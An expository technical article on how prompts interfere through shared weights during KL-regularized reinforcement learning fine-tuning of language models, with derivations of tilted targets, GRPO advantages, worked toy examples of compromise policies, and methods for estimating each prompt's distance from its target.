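# Gradient interference across prompts during reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

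## What reinforcement learning asks of a model on each prompt

Gradient interference is the effect that training a model on one task has on its performance at another when both tasks use the same weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output. The effect can help or harm. In language models it arises, among other places, in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a late stage of training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. In this stage the model writes answers to a large collection of questions, a program or a second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Good answers differ from question to question, but the model uses one set of weights for all of them, so an adjustment for a geometry problem also changes, slightly or substantially, what the model writes when someone asks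 it for a Python function.

A prompt, $x$, is the text the model receives, and a response, $y$, is all the text it writes back. The model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. The reward, $r(x,y)$, is a number that scores a response.

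The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that it usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. For example, if the training data pairs the question "What is the capital of Peru?" with the answer "Lima", SFT raises the probability of "Lima" after that question.

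In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that returns 1 or 0 after, for example, comparing the last line of a mathematics solution with the known answer or running tests on a piece of code. According to Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, the two settings have the same underlying objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

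### The best policy for one prompt

That objective has two parts, a reward to raise and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

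$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ permits a larger departure. The penalty keeps the model near the responses on which a learned reward is accurate, and helps stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them can change its value. If $p$ splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and $q$ splits it 90/10, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.51 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.37.

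Now fix a single prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and let $q$ be any candidate distribution over responses. Its score is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one. So divide it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and give the result a name:

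$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is never negative, so the score is highest only when $q = \pi^*$. This $\pi^*$ is the tilted target, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$ and normalized. (Fan gets the same answer through a longer derivation with a Lagrange multiplier.) The identity also shows that any other policy scores below the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from the target.

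Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy solves the problem 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target solves it about 45% of the time. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.5$ to estimate $\beta \log Z$ for each prompt from samples of the reference policy, but sets $\beta$ to 0.001 for training. At 0.001, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ has more than 400 digits, so the target puts practically all its probability on correct responses wherever the reference policy had any realistic chance of producing one. If that chance was exactly zero, it stays zero for every $\beta$, because the target only reweights responses the reference policy can produce.

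The tilt also preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. If one correct proof was three times as likely as another under the reference policy, it remains three times as likely under the target, because both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) emphasize this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* because real training often fails to preserve it.

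Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. They treat choosing a target distribution and approximating it with a network as separate problems. Interference between prompts is part of the approximation problem.

In places, practice doesn't follow the formula very closely. Fan notes that common algorithms optimize stand-ins for this objective, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that many developers leave out the explicit penalty. With $\beta = 0$ there is no unique target, because all policies that always answer correctly score equally well. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still think the penalized objective is a reasonable model, because training starts from the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy stays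 nearby. That argument supports using the tilted target as a yardstick, but it doesn't establish that an unpenalized run moves toward that target.

### Many prompts, one set of weights

Put the average over prompts back, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

a sum with one term for each prompt, weighted by how often the prompt comes up. Imagine the policy as an enormous table with a row for every prompt and a column for every response. Each term involves one row and no other. One can therefore fill in the rows one at a time, set each to its own tilted target, and bring every divergence to zero at once. Nothing trades off against anything. Even the frequencies of the prompts drop out, provided that none is zero. Rafailov and colleagues derive their solution for just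 this case, "a general non-parametric policy class", and the result holds for every prompt in the training distribution.

Unlike such a table, a neural network computes every row from the same weights $\theta$, so training cannot edit the row for one prompt while holding all the others fixed. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coupling of prompts through shared parameters. The coupling doesn't necessarily put the targets out of reach, since a large network may have enough capacity to meet all of them or come very close. Which policy results when it doesn't is a separate question.

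The sharing is easy to see in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices in a rank-16 addition, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, have 131,072 in total. In one experiment, Barakat and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on 2,000 problems using rank-16 additions with 2,637,824 trainable numbers in all. Whatever the model learned about any of the problems had to go into those numbers.

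### From rewards to weight updates

Training can't write the target into the network directly, because nobody can list all possible responses. It works from samples. The policy gradient rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Training samples a response from the model, finds the direction in weight space that would make that response more likely, and moves the weights along it in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many samples, this gives the direction that most increases the expected reward on the prompt. For a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the probability of success, $p(x)$. Training usually includes the penalty by subtracting $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the reward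 of each response. The resulting direction for one prompt is its per-prompt gradient, and a training step follows an average of these gradients over a batch.

Raw rewards make for noisy estimates, so most algorithms first subtract a baseline, some guess at how well the model does on the prompt anyway. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. This saves training a second network to predict it. The algorithm then divides by the spread of the group. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give the resulting advantage of response $i$ as

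$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group mean, $\mathrm{std}(r)$ its standard deviation and $\delta$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far beyond its old value in one round of updates. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the step from its own reward, though the step can still change the model's answers to it.

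The division changes what training maximizes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, training maximizes the average of $p(x)$ without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, and the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p(x)}$ with it. The slope of the arcsine expression is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain in success is weighted by 2 on a prompt that the model solves half the time and by about 10 on one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. This would hardly matter for the table with free rows, since both objectives are highest at $p = 1$. For a network with shared weights, it affects which prompts get worse when improving one prompt harms another.

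Developers often report success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt, this equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is correct. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of about 57%. For a set of prompts, pass@k is averaged, and when $k > 1$ the average depends on how success is spread across the prompts. Two prompts with success rates of 50% each have the same average pass@1 as two with rates of 90% and 10%, but the average pass@8 is above 99% for the first pair and about 78% for the second.

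### Conflict, interference and negative transfer

Two gradients can be compared by their inner product or their cosine similarity. The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In a toy model with two weights, the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ have an inner product of $2 - 3 = -1$. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives about −0.14 here. It always lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction). Making one gradient ten times longer changes the inner product to −10 but leaves the cosine unchanged. In a space of millions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so even a cosine of a few hundredths can be far from what chance would produce.

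Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Conflict depends on the current weights, so it may be gone a few hundred steps later. Interference is the effect of an update for one prompt on the model's performance on another, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Barakat and colleagues define interference by the sign of the inner product, which is right for a small enough step straight along the gradient. But actual steps have a finite length, and popular optimizers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so an update may do no harm even when the gradients for two prompts conflict, and may do harm when they don't.

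Negative transfer is a comparison between training runs. Say a model trained only on coding prompts solves 60% of a held-out set of coding problems, and the same model trained on coding and mathematics together solves 57%. The missing three points are negative transfer, at least if both runs saw the same amount of coding; otherwise some of the gap may be plain lack of practice. Measuring conflict along the way can't settle the matter, because two prompts may conflict for much of a run and both end up solved. (Barakat and colleagues use "negative transfer" more loosely, for the harm done by a single update.)

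A model could lose variety in its responses even if it trained on only one prompt. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that training on a model's own samples tends to concentrate its responses on a smaller set, as a by-product of optimization, even where the tilted target would have kept the variety. Attributing a loss on one prompt to the other prompts in the mix therefore requires knowing how much would have been lost by training on that prompt alone.

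### Two rewards on the same prompt

Researchers also use the word "conflict" for a disagreement between several rewards on one prompt. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of three programs written for the same task and run on the same three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first is better than the third, but whether it is better than the second depends on how much each test matters, which training cannot determine. A reward for passing every test gives all three programs zero, while a reward for the fraction of tests passed ranks the first program highest and ties the other two.

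When the tests for a single prompt disagree, a table with a free row for every prompt doesn't resolve the conflict. Someone has to decide how to combine the tests into one reward, which then gives the prompt one tilted target, like any other prompt. Conflict between prompts arises only after that, when the same weights have to fit many targets.

In experiments the two can be hard to tell apart. Yamashita and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to solve mathematics problems while following instructions about the form of the answer, and tested it on 420 such problems. When trained with GRPO and rewarded only for meeting every requirement, the model got 31.4% of the mathematics right and followed all the instructions 55.7% of the time. When rewarded for the fraction of requirements met, it scored 27.1% and 76.0%. This apparent trade-off between two demands on the same prompt disappeared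 when the model could reason at length before answering, and the fractional reward then did better on both measures.

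## What policy results when prompts share weights

As shown above, the penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the average KL divergence from the tilted targets, with each prompt weighted by how often it appears in training. When a network can't match every prompt's target, the best policy the network can represent is therefore the one with the smallest average divergence, called the compromise policy.

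Let $w_x$ be the frequency of prompt $x$ and $g_x(\theta)$ its per-prompt gradient. At the best shared policy,

$$\sum_x w_x\, g_x(\theta) = 0, \qquad g_x(\theta) = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

At a stationary point, only the weighted sum of the per-prompt gradients has to be zero. The individual gradients may all be zero, in which case no small change would help any prompt, or they may be large and cancel each other. The sum is also zero at local optima that are worse than the best shared policy, and training may stop before reaching an optimum that the network could represent.

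### Opposite rewards and one shared logit

In a simple example, a policy can give either a brief or a detailed answer to each of two prompts. Prompt A is a quick factual question, with a reward of 1 for a brief answer and 0 for a detailed one. Prompt B asks for a tutorial, and the rewards are reversed. The reference policy gives each answer half the time on both prompts, and $\beta = 1$. The target is then a brief answer 73.1% of the time for A and 26.9% of the time for B.

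Now suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, the logit (log-odds) of a brief answer on either prompt, so that a brief answer has probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ whatever the question. If the prompts are equally frequent, the best $\theta$ is 0, which makes the policy 50/50 and puts it 0.120 nats from each target. The model starts there, and the gradients of +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B cancel, so training does not move it toward either target.

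If prompt A is sampled three times as often as prompt B, the best $\theta$ is 0.5, which makes 62.2% of answers brief. The policy is then 0.028 nats from A's target and 0.273 nats from B's. The gradients are about +0.118 for A and −0.353 for B, and they cancel because A's gets three times the weight.

The average reward at such an optimum can't be lower than the reference policy's. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this holds for any class of policies, provided that the reward is accurate. The reference policy is itself a candidate and has no penalty, so the optimum must have at least as much average reward to make up for its own penalty. The reward on a single prompt can still fall. With weights of 3:1, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while the reward on B drops from 0.50 to 0.38.

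Yamashita and colleagues note that every policy is the exact optimum for some reward, namely $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. For the 3:1 compromise, this implicit reward is 0.5 higher for brief answers on both prompts, so on B the model behaves as if someone had trained it on B alone with a reward for the wrong answer.

### Why the rewards average here

The value 0.5 is the average reward advantage of a brief answer, $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1)$. It comes from a classical identity about combining probability distributions, which *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) restates. If a single distribution $q$ has to serve for every prompt, then

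$$\sum_x w_x\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*_x) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^G) - \log c, \qquad \pi^G(y) = \frac{1}{c}\prod_x \pi^*_x(y)^{w_x}.$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^G$ sum to one. The best choice is $q = \pi^G$, the normalized geometric mean of the targets, and $-\log c$ is the divergence that no choice of $q$ can remove. It equals 0.120 nats at equal weights and 0.089 at 3:1. When all the targets are tilts of the same reference policy, their exponents add, and

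$$\pi^G(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_x w_x\, r_x(y)\Big),$$

which is the reference policy tilted by the average reward.

The best single policy depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) compares the two orders. When the policy comes first, as in reinforcement learning, the best single distribution is a normalized product of the targets, and when the target comes first, it is their ordinary weighted average, or mixture. Supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from each prompt's target puts the target first. For the two prompts above, the two orders give nearly the same policy at $\beta = 1$ but very different ones at $\beta = 0.1$.

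| $\beta$ | Brief answers in A's target | Distance from each target, equal weights | Brief answers at 3:1, policy first | Brief answers at 3:1, target first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.120 nats | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.434 nats | 73.1% | 69.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 4.307 nats | 99.3% | 75.0% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the reinforcement learning policy increasingly favors the answers rewarded on the more frequent prompt. At $\beta = 0.001$, training on 51% A and 49% B leaves only about two detailed answers in a billion. The mixture instead roughly keeps the proportions of the training data, so it still produces answers suited to B. It earns less reward on average, about 0.63 against 0.75 when A outnumbers B 3:1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

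### When the rewards do not simply average

In a real model the reference policy differs from prompt to prompt, and fine-tuning usually makes changes that the prompts share rather than giving them all the same distribution. If one distribution did have to serve for every prompt, the identity would give the geometric mean of the reference policies, tilted by the average reward. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves a related problem, with one reward and several reference policies.

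Suppose, then, that the reference policy gives brief answers 50% of the time on A and 99% of the time on B, and that fine-tuning can only add the same number $\theta$ to both logits. Let $\Delta_x$ be the reward advantage of a brief answer, +1 on A and −1 on B, and let $p_x$ be the probability of a brief answer after training. Setting the weighted gradients to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\sum_x w_x\, p_x(1-p_x)\,\Delta_x}{\sum_x w_x\, p_x(1-p_x)}.$$

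Each reward now counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$ as well as to frequency. This factor is largest at 50% and almost zero near 0% and 100%. With equal frequencies and $\beta = 1$, the solution is $\theta \approx 0.96$, not 0. Brief answers rise to 72.4% on A, just under the target of 73.1%. They also rise on B, from 99% to 99.6%, although B's target is 97.3%. The outcome is lopsided because the same change in the logit has little effect on a probability already close to 1, so missing B's target lowers the objective by only 0.016 nats.

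For a general network there is no closed formula of this kind, but Gopalan and colleagues derive one for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference:

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, F^{\dagger}\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r]\,\Big|_{\theta_0}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the reference model's weights, and the gradient is taken of the reward averaged over prompts. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the policy on average, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. Multiplying the gradient by $F^{\dagger}$ makes training move furthest in directions that raise reward without altering the policy much. The network therefore averages gradients, each of which depends on the features of its prompt. It averages the reward advantages themselves only in special cases, such as the shared logit with a common reference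 policy.

Quite different rewards can therefore produce the same shared policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that, in this approximation, two rewards have the same optimum exactly when they give the same averaged gradient. The opposite rewards on A and B, for example, have the same optimum as no reward at all when A and B are equally frequent and have a common 50/50 reference.

A policy with limited weights can also miss its target when there is only one prompt. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the target gives the three responses 24%, 67% and 9%. The closest available policy is 0.155 nats away and gives them 9%, 66% and 25%, because raising the second response's probability necessarily lowers the first's.

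### Conflicting gradients without a compromise

The model now has two weights, $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$. The logit of a brief answer on prompt $x$ is the inner product $\theta \cdot f_x$, where $f_x$ is a vector of features that the network computes from the prompt's text. The two prompts have features $f_A = (1, 0)$ and $f_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. This time the brief answer earns the reward on both prompts. The reference policy is again 50/50 and $\beta = 1$, so the target logit is 1 on both prompts.

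Training starts at $\theta = (0, 0)$, where the gradients are $(0.25, 0)$ for A and $(-0.15, 0.2)$ for B, with a cosine similarity of −0.6. A step along A's gradient that raises A's logit by 0.1 lowers B's by 0.06. The prompts interfere negatively, in Barakat and colleagues' terminology, even though their rewards favor the same answer.

Yet the policy can meet both targets exactly, since $\theta = (1, 2)$ satisfies both $\theta_1 = 1$ and $-0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2 = 1$. The average of the two starting gradients is $(0.05, 0.1)$, which points from $(0,0)$ toward this solution. Along the line between them, the two logits are equal and rising, and the cosine between the gradients stays at −0.6 until both gradients shrink to zero at the solution. Measuring the gradients during training would therefore show a conflict at every step, even though the run continuously improves both prompts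 and brings both to their targets.

The conflict slows learning. The averaged gradient raises each logit at 40% of the speed it would with perpendicular features of the same length. At a cosine of −0.99, that falls to 1%, and the exact solution moves out to roughly $(1, 14.1)$. A run that ended early would then look very much like a compromise. At a cosine of exactly −1, with $f_B = (-1, 0)$, no exact solution exists. The logits become $\theta_1$ and $-\theta_1$, so the model can't give brief answers more often on one prompt without giving them less often on the other.

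Prompts whose gradients agree at the start of training can still conflict later. Suppose A and B again share one logit, and a brief answer earns a reward of 1 on A and 3 on B. The target probability of a brief answer is then 73.1% for A and 95.3% for B. Both gradients initially raise the probability, but they oppose each other once it passes 73.1%. Training on both prompts equally often settles at 88.1%, which is above A's target and below B's.

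### What forces a compromise

The policy has to compromise when no single setting of the weights meets every target. In models like the one above, with two responses per prompt and logits of the form $\theta \cdot f_x$, the features of three prompts are always linearly dependent because they have only two dimensions. Two weights can therefore meet all three targets only if the targets satisfy the same linear dependence. For example, $\theta = (1, 2)$ meets the targets of A and B, the pair with conflicting gradients, and gives a third prompt C with features $(0, 1)$ a logit of 2. If C rewards brief answers as A and B do, its target is 1, so the policy has to compromise among the three. If the reward on C is 2 instead, all three targets are met.

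For the same reason, the parameter count is little help in judging whether shared weights can fit every problem's target. The LoRA experiment by Barakat and colleagues had about 2.6 million trainable parameters for 2,000 problems. Each problem may need many parameters, because its target is a distribution over whole responses rather than a single logit. But many of the required changes may be the same across problems, which would reduce the total needed.

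In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change can reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. They trained teacher models with reinforcement learning, froze the original models, and added a trainable vector to the output of each selected layer. Each vector was the same for every prompt and token. When trained to imitate the teacher, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning on most tasks. A constant vector can still affect answers differently because later layers combine it with what they compute from the prompt.

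Cai and colleagues also found that fixed vectors performed worse near the model's output, where few layers remain to do that combining. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved results at all four of the late layers they tried, but a control with as many parameters and a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement. At least in those layers, fixed vectors were limited more by their inability to treat inputs differently than by their number of parameters. Because Cai and colleagues trained a separate teacher for each task, their result suggests that one task may need little capacity, but it doesn't establish that a single vector could serve tasks with opposing demands.

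Prompt frequencies determine where the compromise lies but not whether one is necessary, as long as none of them is zero. In practice, choices that seem unrelated to frequency can set the weights. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, fit one model to per-prompt tilted targets by regression, using stored responses from several sources. The target for a stored response doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but the response's weight in the total loss depends on how often training draws it. Reward size also acts as a weight. On a shared logit with a common reference, tripling the reward on A triples A's contribution to the average.

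$\beta$ affects how far apart the targets are. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a sharpness factor, which is the reward gap between two responses divided by $\beta$. The target multiplies the odds of the better response by the exponential of this factor. In the example with conflicting gradients, halving $\beta$ moves the solution from $(1,2)$ to $(2,4)$, and the policy can still reach both targets. When prompts share a logit and have opposite rewards, halving $\beta$ more than triples the distance from each target.

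A large $\beta$ would keep all the targets near the reference policy and make any compromise mild, but it would also limit what the model can learn. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with sharpness factors of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. With lower sharpness, accuracy leveled off later but ended lower. Even a factor of 200 makes the target practically deterministic, so a forced compromise would be severe in all these runs, and they provide little evidence about settings where it would be mild.

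### Shared capacity and negative transfer

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves some of this for linear regression. The model has a shared matrix $B$ that compresses an input of $d$ numbers to $r$ numbers, and a separate output vector $A_i$ for each of $k$ tasks. It predicts $XBA_i$ for input $X$ on task $i$. Let $\theta_i$ be the best solution for task $i$ alone. If $r \ge k$, the joint problem has an optimum with $BA_i = \theta_i$ for every task, because the single-task solutions can be columns of $B$ and each output vector can select its own column.

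With that much capacity, no task needs to lose performance, but none benefits from the others. Wu and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a task with little data may do better when trained with a related one. They recommend a shared module smaller than the separate models combined. They also warn that too small a module may cause negative transfer, but their proposition proves only that a large enough module can avoid it.

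They also analyze tasks that have the same inputs but different labels, when the shared module has too little capacity to fit them all. The best shared module then keeps the $r$ strongest directions in a weighted sum over the tasks' labels. Suppose there are three noise-free tasks with perpendicular label vectors of equal length, and $r = 2$. The model fits the two tasks with the largest weights exactly and predicts zero for the third. The squared loss therefore distributes error unevenly across tasks, as the small-$\beta$ objective did on A and B.

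Negative transfer in their results has causes besides capacity. In a simulation with $r = 1$, two regression tasks had nearly the same solution (cosine 0.96). The source task helped the target task when the inputs of both varied along the same directions, but when they varied along different directions, it hurt the target task until that task had enough data of its own. This is partly an effect of finite data, which the average-KL identity leaves out because it concerns the objective rather than a sample from it.

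Wu and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network on six text classification tasks, varying its capacity from 5 to 500. Joint training worked best at a capacity of 100, whereas the best single-task networks had a total capacity of 1,205. Compared with those networks, joint training raised accuracy on four tasks and lowered it on two. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7% on classifying questions by type, and from 91.5% to 89.5% on telling subjective from objective sentences. Limited capacity can't fully explain the drop on question classification, since larger shared networks did worse on average.

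*Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) gives a more direct reason to doubt that a larger model prevents negative transfer. The researchers widened a graph network for the pair of tasks with the strongest negative transfer, but the negative transfer persisted, which they attribute to differences in the data. This is weak evidence about language models, since it comes from one pair of tasks in another kind of network. A wider network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find, or that doesn't carry over to new data.

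Unlike the model of Wu and colleagues, language models have no separate output vector for each task, so only the prompt text identifies the task. Two prompts with nearly the same features and opposite rewards will be hard for a language model of any size to separate.

### Pareto-stationary points

A setting of the weights is Pareto-stationary when no small step improves every task at once, to a first approximation. (Yamashita and colleagues compare responses to one prompt in a similar way; here the comparison is between settings of the weights.) By a standard result in linear algebra, this is the same as saying that some weights $\lambda_x \ge 0$, adding up to 1, make the gradients cancel:

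$$\sum_x \lambda_x\, g_x(\theta) = 0.$$

Training on the weighted average stops at Pareto-stationary points where $\lambda_x = w_x$, meaning that the prompts' gradients sum to zero when each is weighted by its prompt's frequency.

With opposite rewards on one shared logit and $\beta = 1$, every policy between the two prompts' targets, from $\theta = -1$ to $\theta = 1$, is Pareto-stationary. Outside this range, a step back toward it improves both prompts' objectives. Maximizing the weighted average of the two objectives gives $\theta = w_A - w_B$. With 3:1 weights, this is $\theta = 0.5$, where a small step toward A's target would lower B's objective by three times as much as it raises A's.

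For the two prompts with conflicting gradients, the weighted average is stationary only at $(1, 2)$ for any positive frequencies, because gradients along two independent directions cancel only if both are zero. Other points are also Pareto-stationary. At $\theta = (1, 0)$, for example, prompt A is at its target, so no step can improve both prompts, even though raising $\theta_2$ would help B without hurting A. A method that stopped at the first Pareto-stationary point it reached could stop there, but training on the average would continue because B's gradient is still nonzero.

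A policy that maximizes a positively weighted average of prompt scores is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that helped one prompt without harming another would have a higher average. But some Pareto-optimal policies don't maximize any weighted average. Suppose a network could represent only three policies, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two prompts. The third is Pareto-optimal, but its weighted average is always 0.4, while one of the other two always averages at least 0.5. Selecting it would require a different objective, such as the lower of the two scores, or a different rule for combining gradients. Gradient surgery, for example, can stop at Pareto-stationary points where gradient ascent on the plain average would keep moving.

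## Estimating how far a trained policy is from each prompt's target

Even without a formula for the compromise policy, anyone who can sample from a trained model and its reference policy can estimate how far the model is from a prompt's tilted target. Rearranging the identity for a single prompt gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log Z(x) - \frac{J_x(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad J_x(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

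No term requires samples from the target. Responses from the trained model give $J_x$: their average reward, minus $\beta$ times the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Responses from the reference policy give $Z(x)$. If the reward is 0 or 1, $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference policy's success rate, $p_0$, and so does the target's success rate, $p^*$:

$$Z(x) = p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0, \qquad p^* = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}.$$

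If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$, then $\log Z$ is 0.823 and the target solves the problem 64.9% of the time. A trained policy that solves it 50% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from the reference is $0.823 - 0.5/0.5 + 0.3 = 0.123$ nats from the target.

The target only reweights correct responses against incorrect ones, so the distance splits into separate parts:

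$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,p^*) + p\,D_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here $p$ is the trained policy's success rate, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the divergence between the two success rates. $D_{\text{correct}}$ is the divergence between the trained and reference policies when both are restricted to correct responses, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for incorrect ones. In the example, 0.046 nats come from solving the problem 50% of the time instead of 64.9%. The other 0.077 come from distortion, which is a change in the relative probabilities among the correct responses, among the incorrect ones, or both. Raising the success rate from 20% to 50% without distortion requires a divergence of 0.223 nats from the reference, and this policy diverged by 0.3.

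The KL divergence here is for whole responses, so a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token amounts to 5 nats over a 500-token response.

### Prompts that the reference policy rarely solves

The estimate of $\log Z$ is noisy. With 24 reference samples at $p_0 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, its standard error is about 0.23 nats, nearly twice the distance in the example. Reducing the error to a tenth of that distance would take more than 8,000 samples. Averaging over many prompts removes much of the random error but leaves a bias. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimates of $\log Z$ and the distance are both too low on average.

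The problem is worst when $p_0$ is near zero. At $p_0 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true $\log Z$ is 0.91 and the target policy answers correctly 60% of the time. But 24 samples have a 79% chance of containing no correct response, in which case the estimated $\log Z$ is 0. A policy at its target would then appear to be −0.91 nats away, even though this distance can't be negative. With one correct response among the 24, the same policy would appear to be 1.06 nats away.

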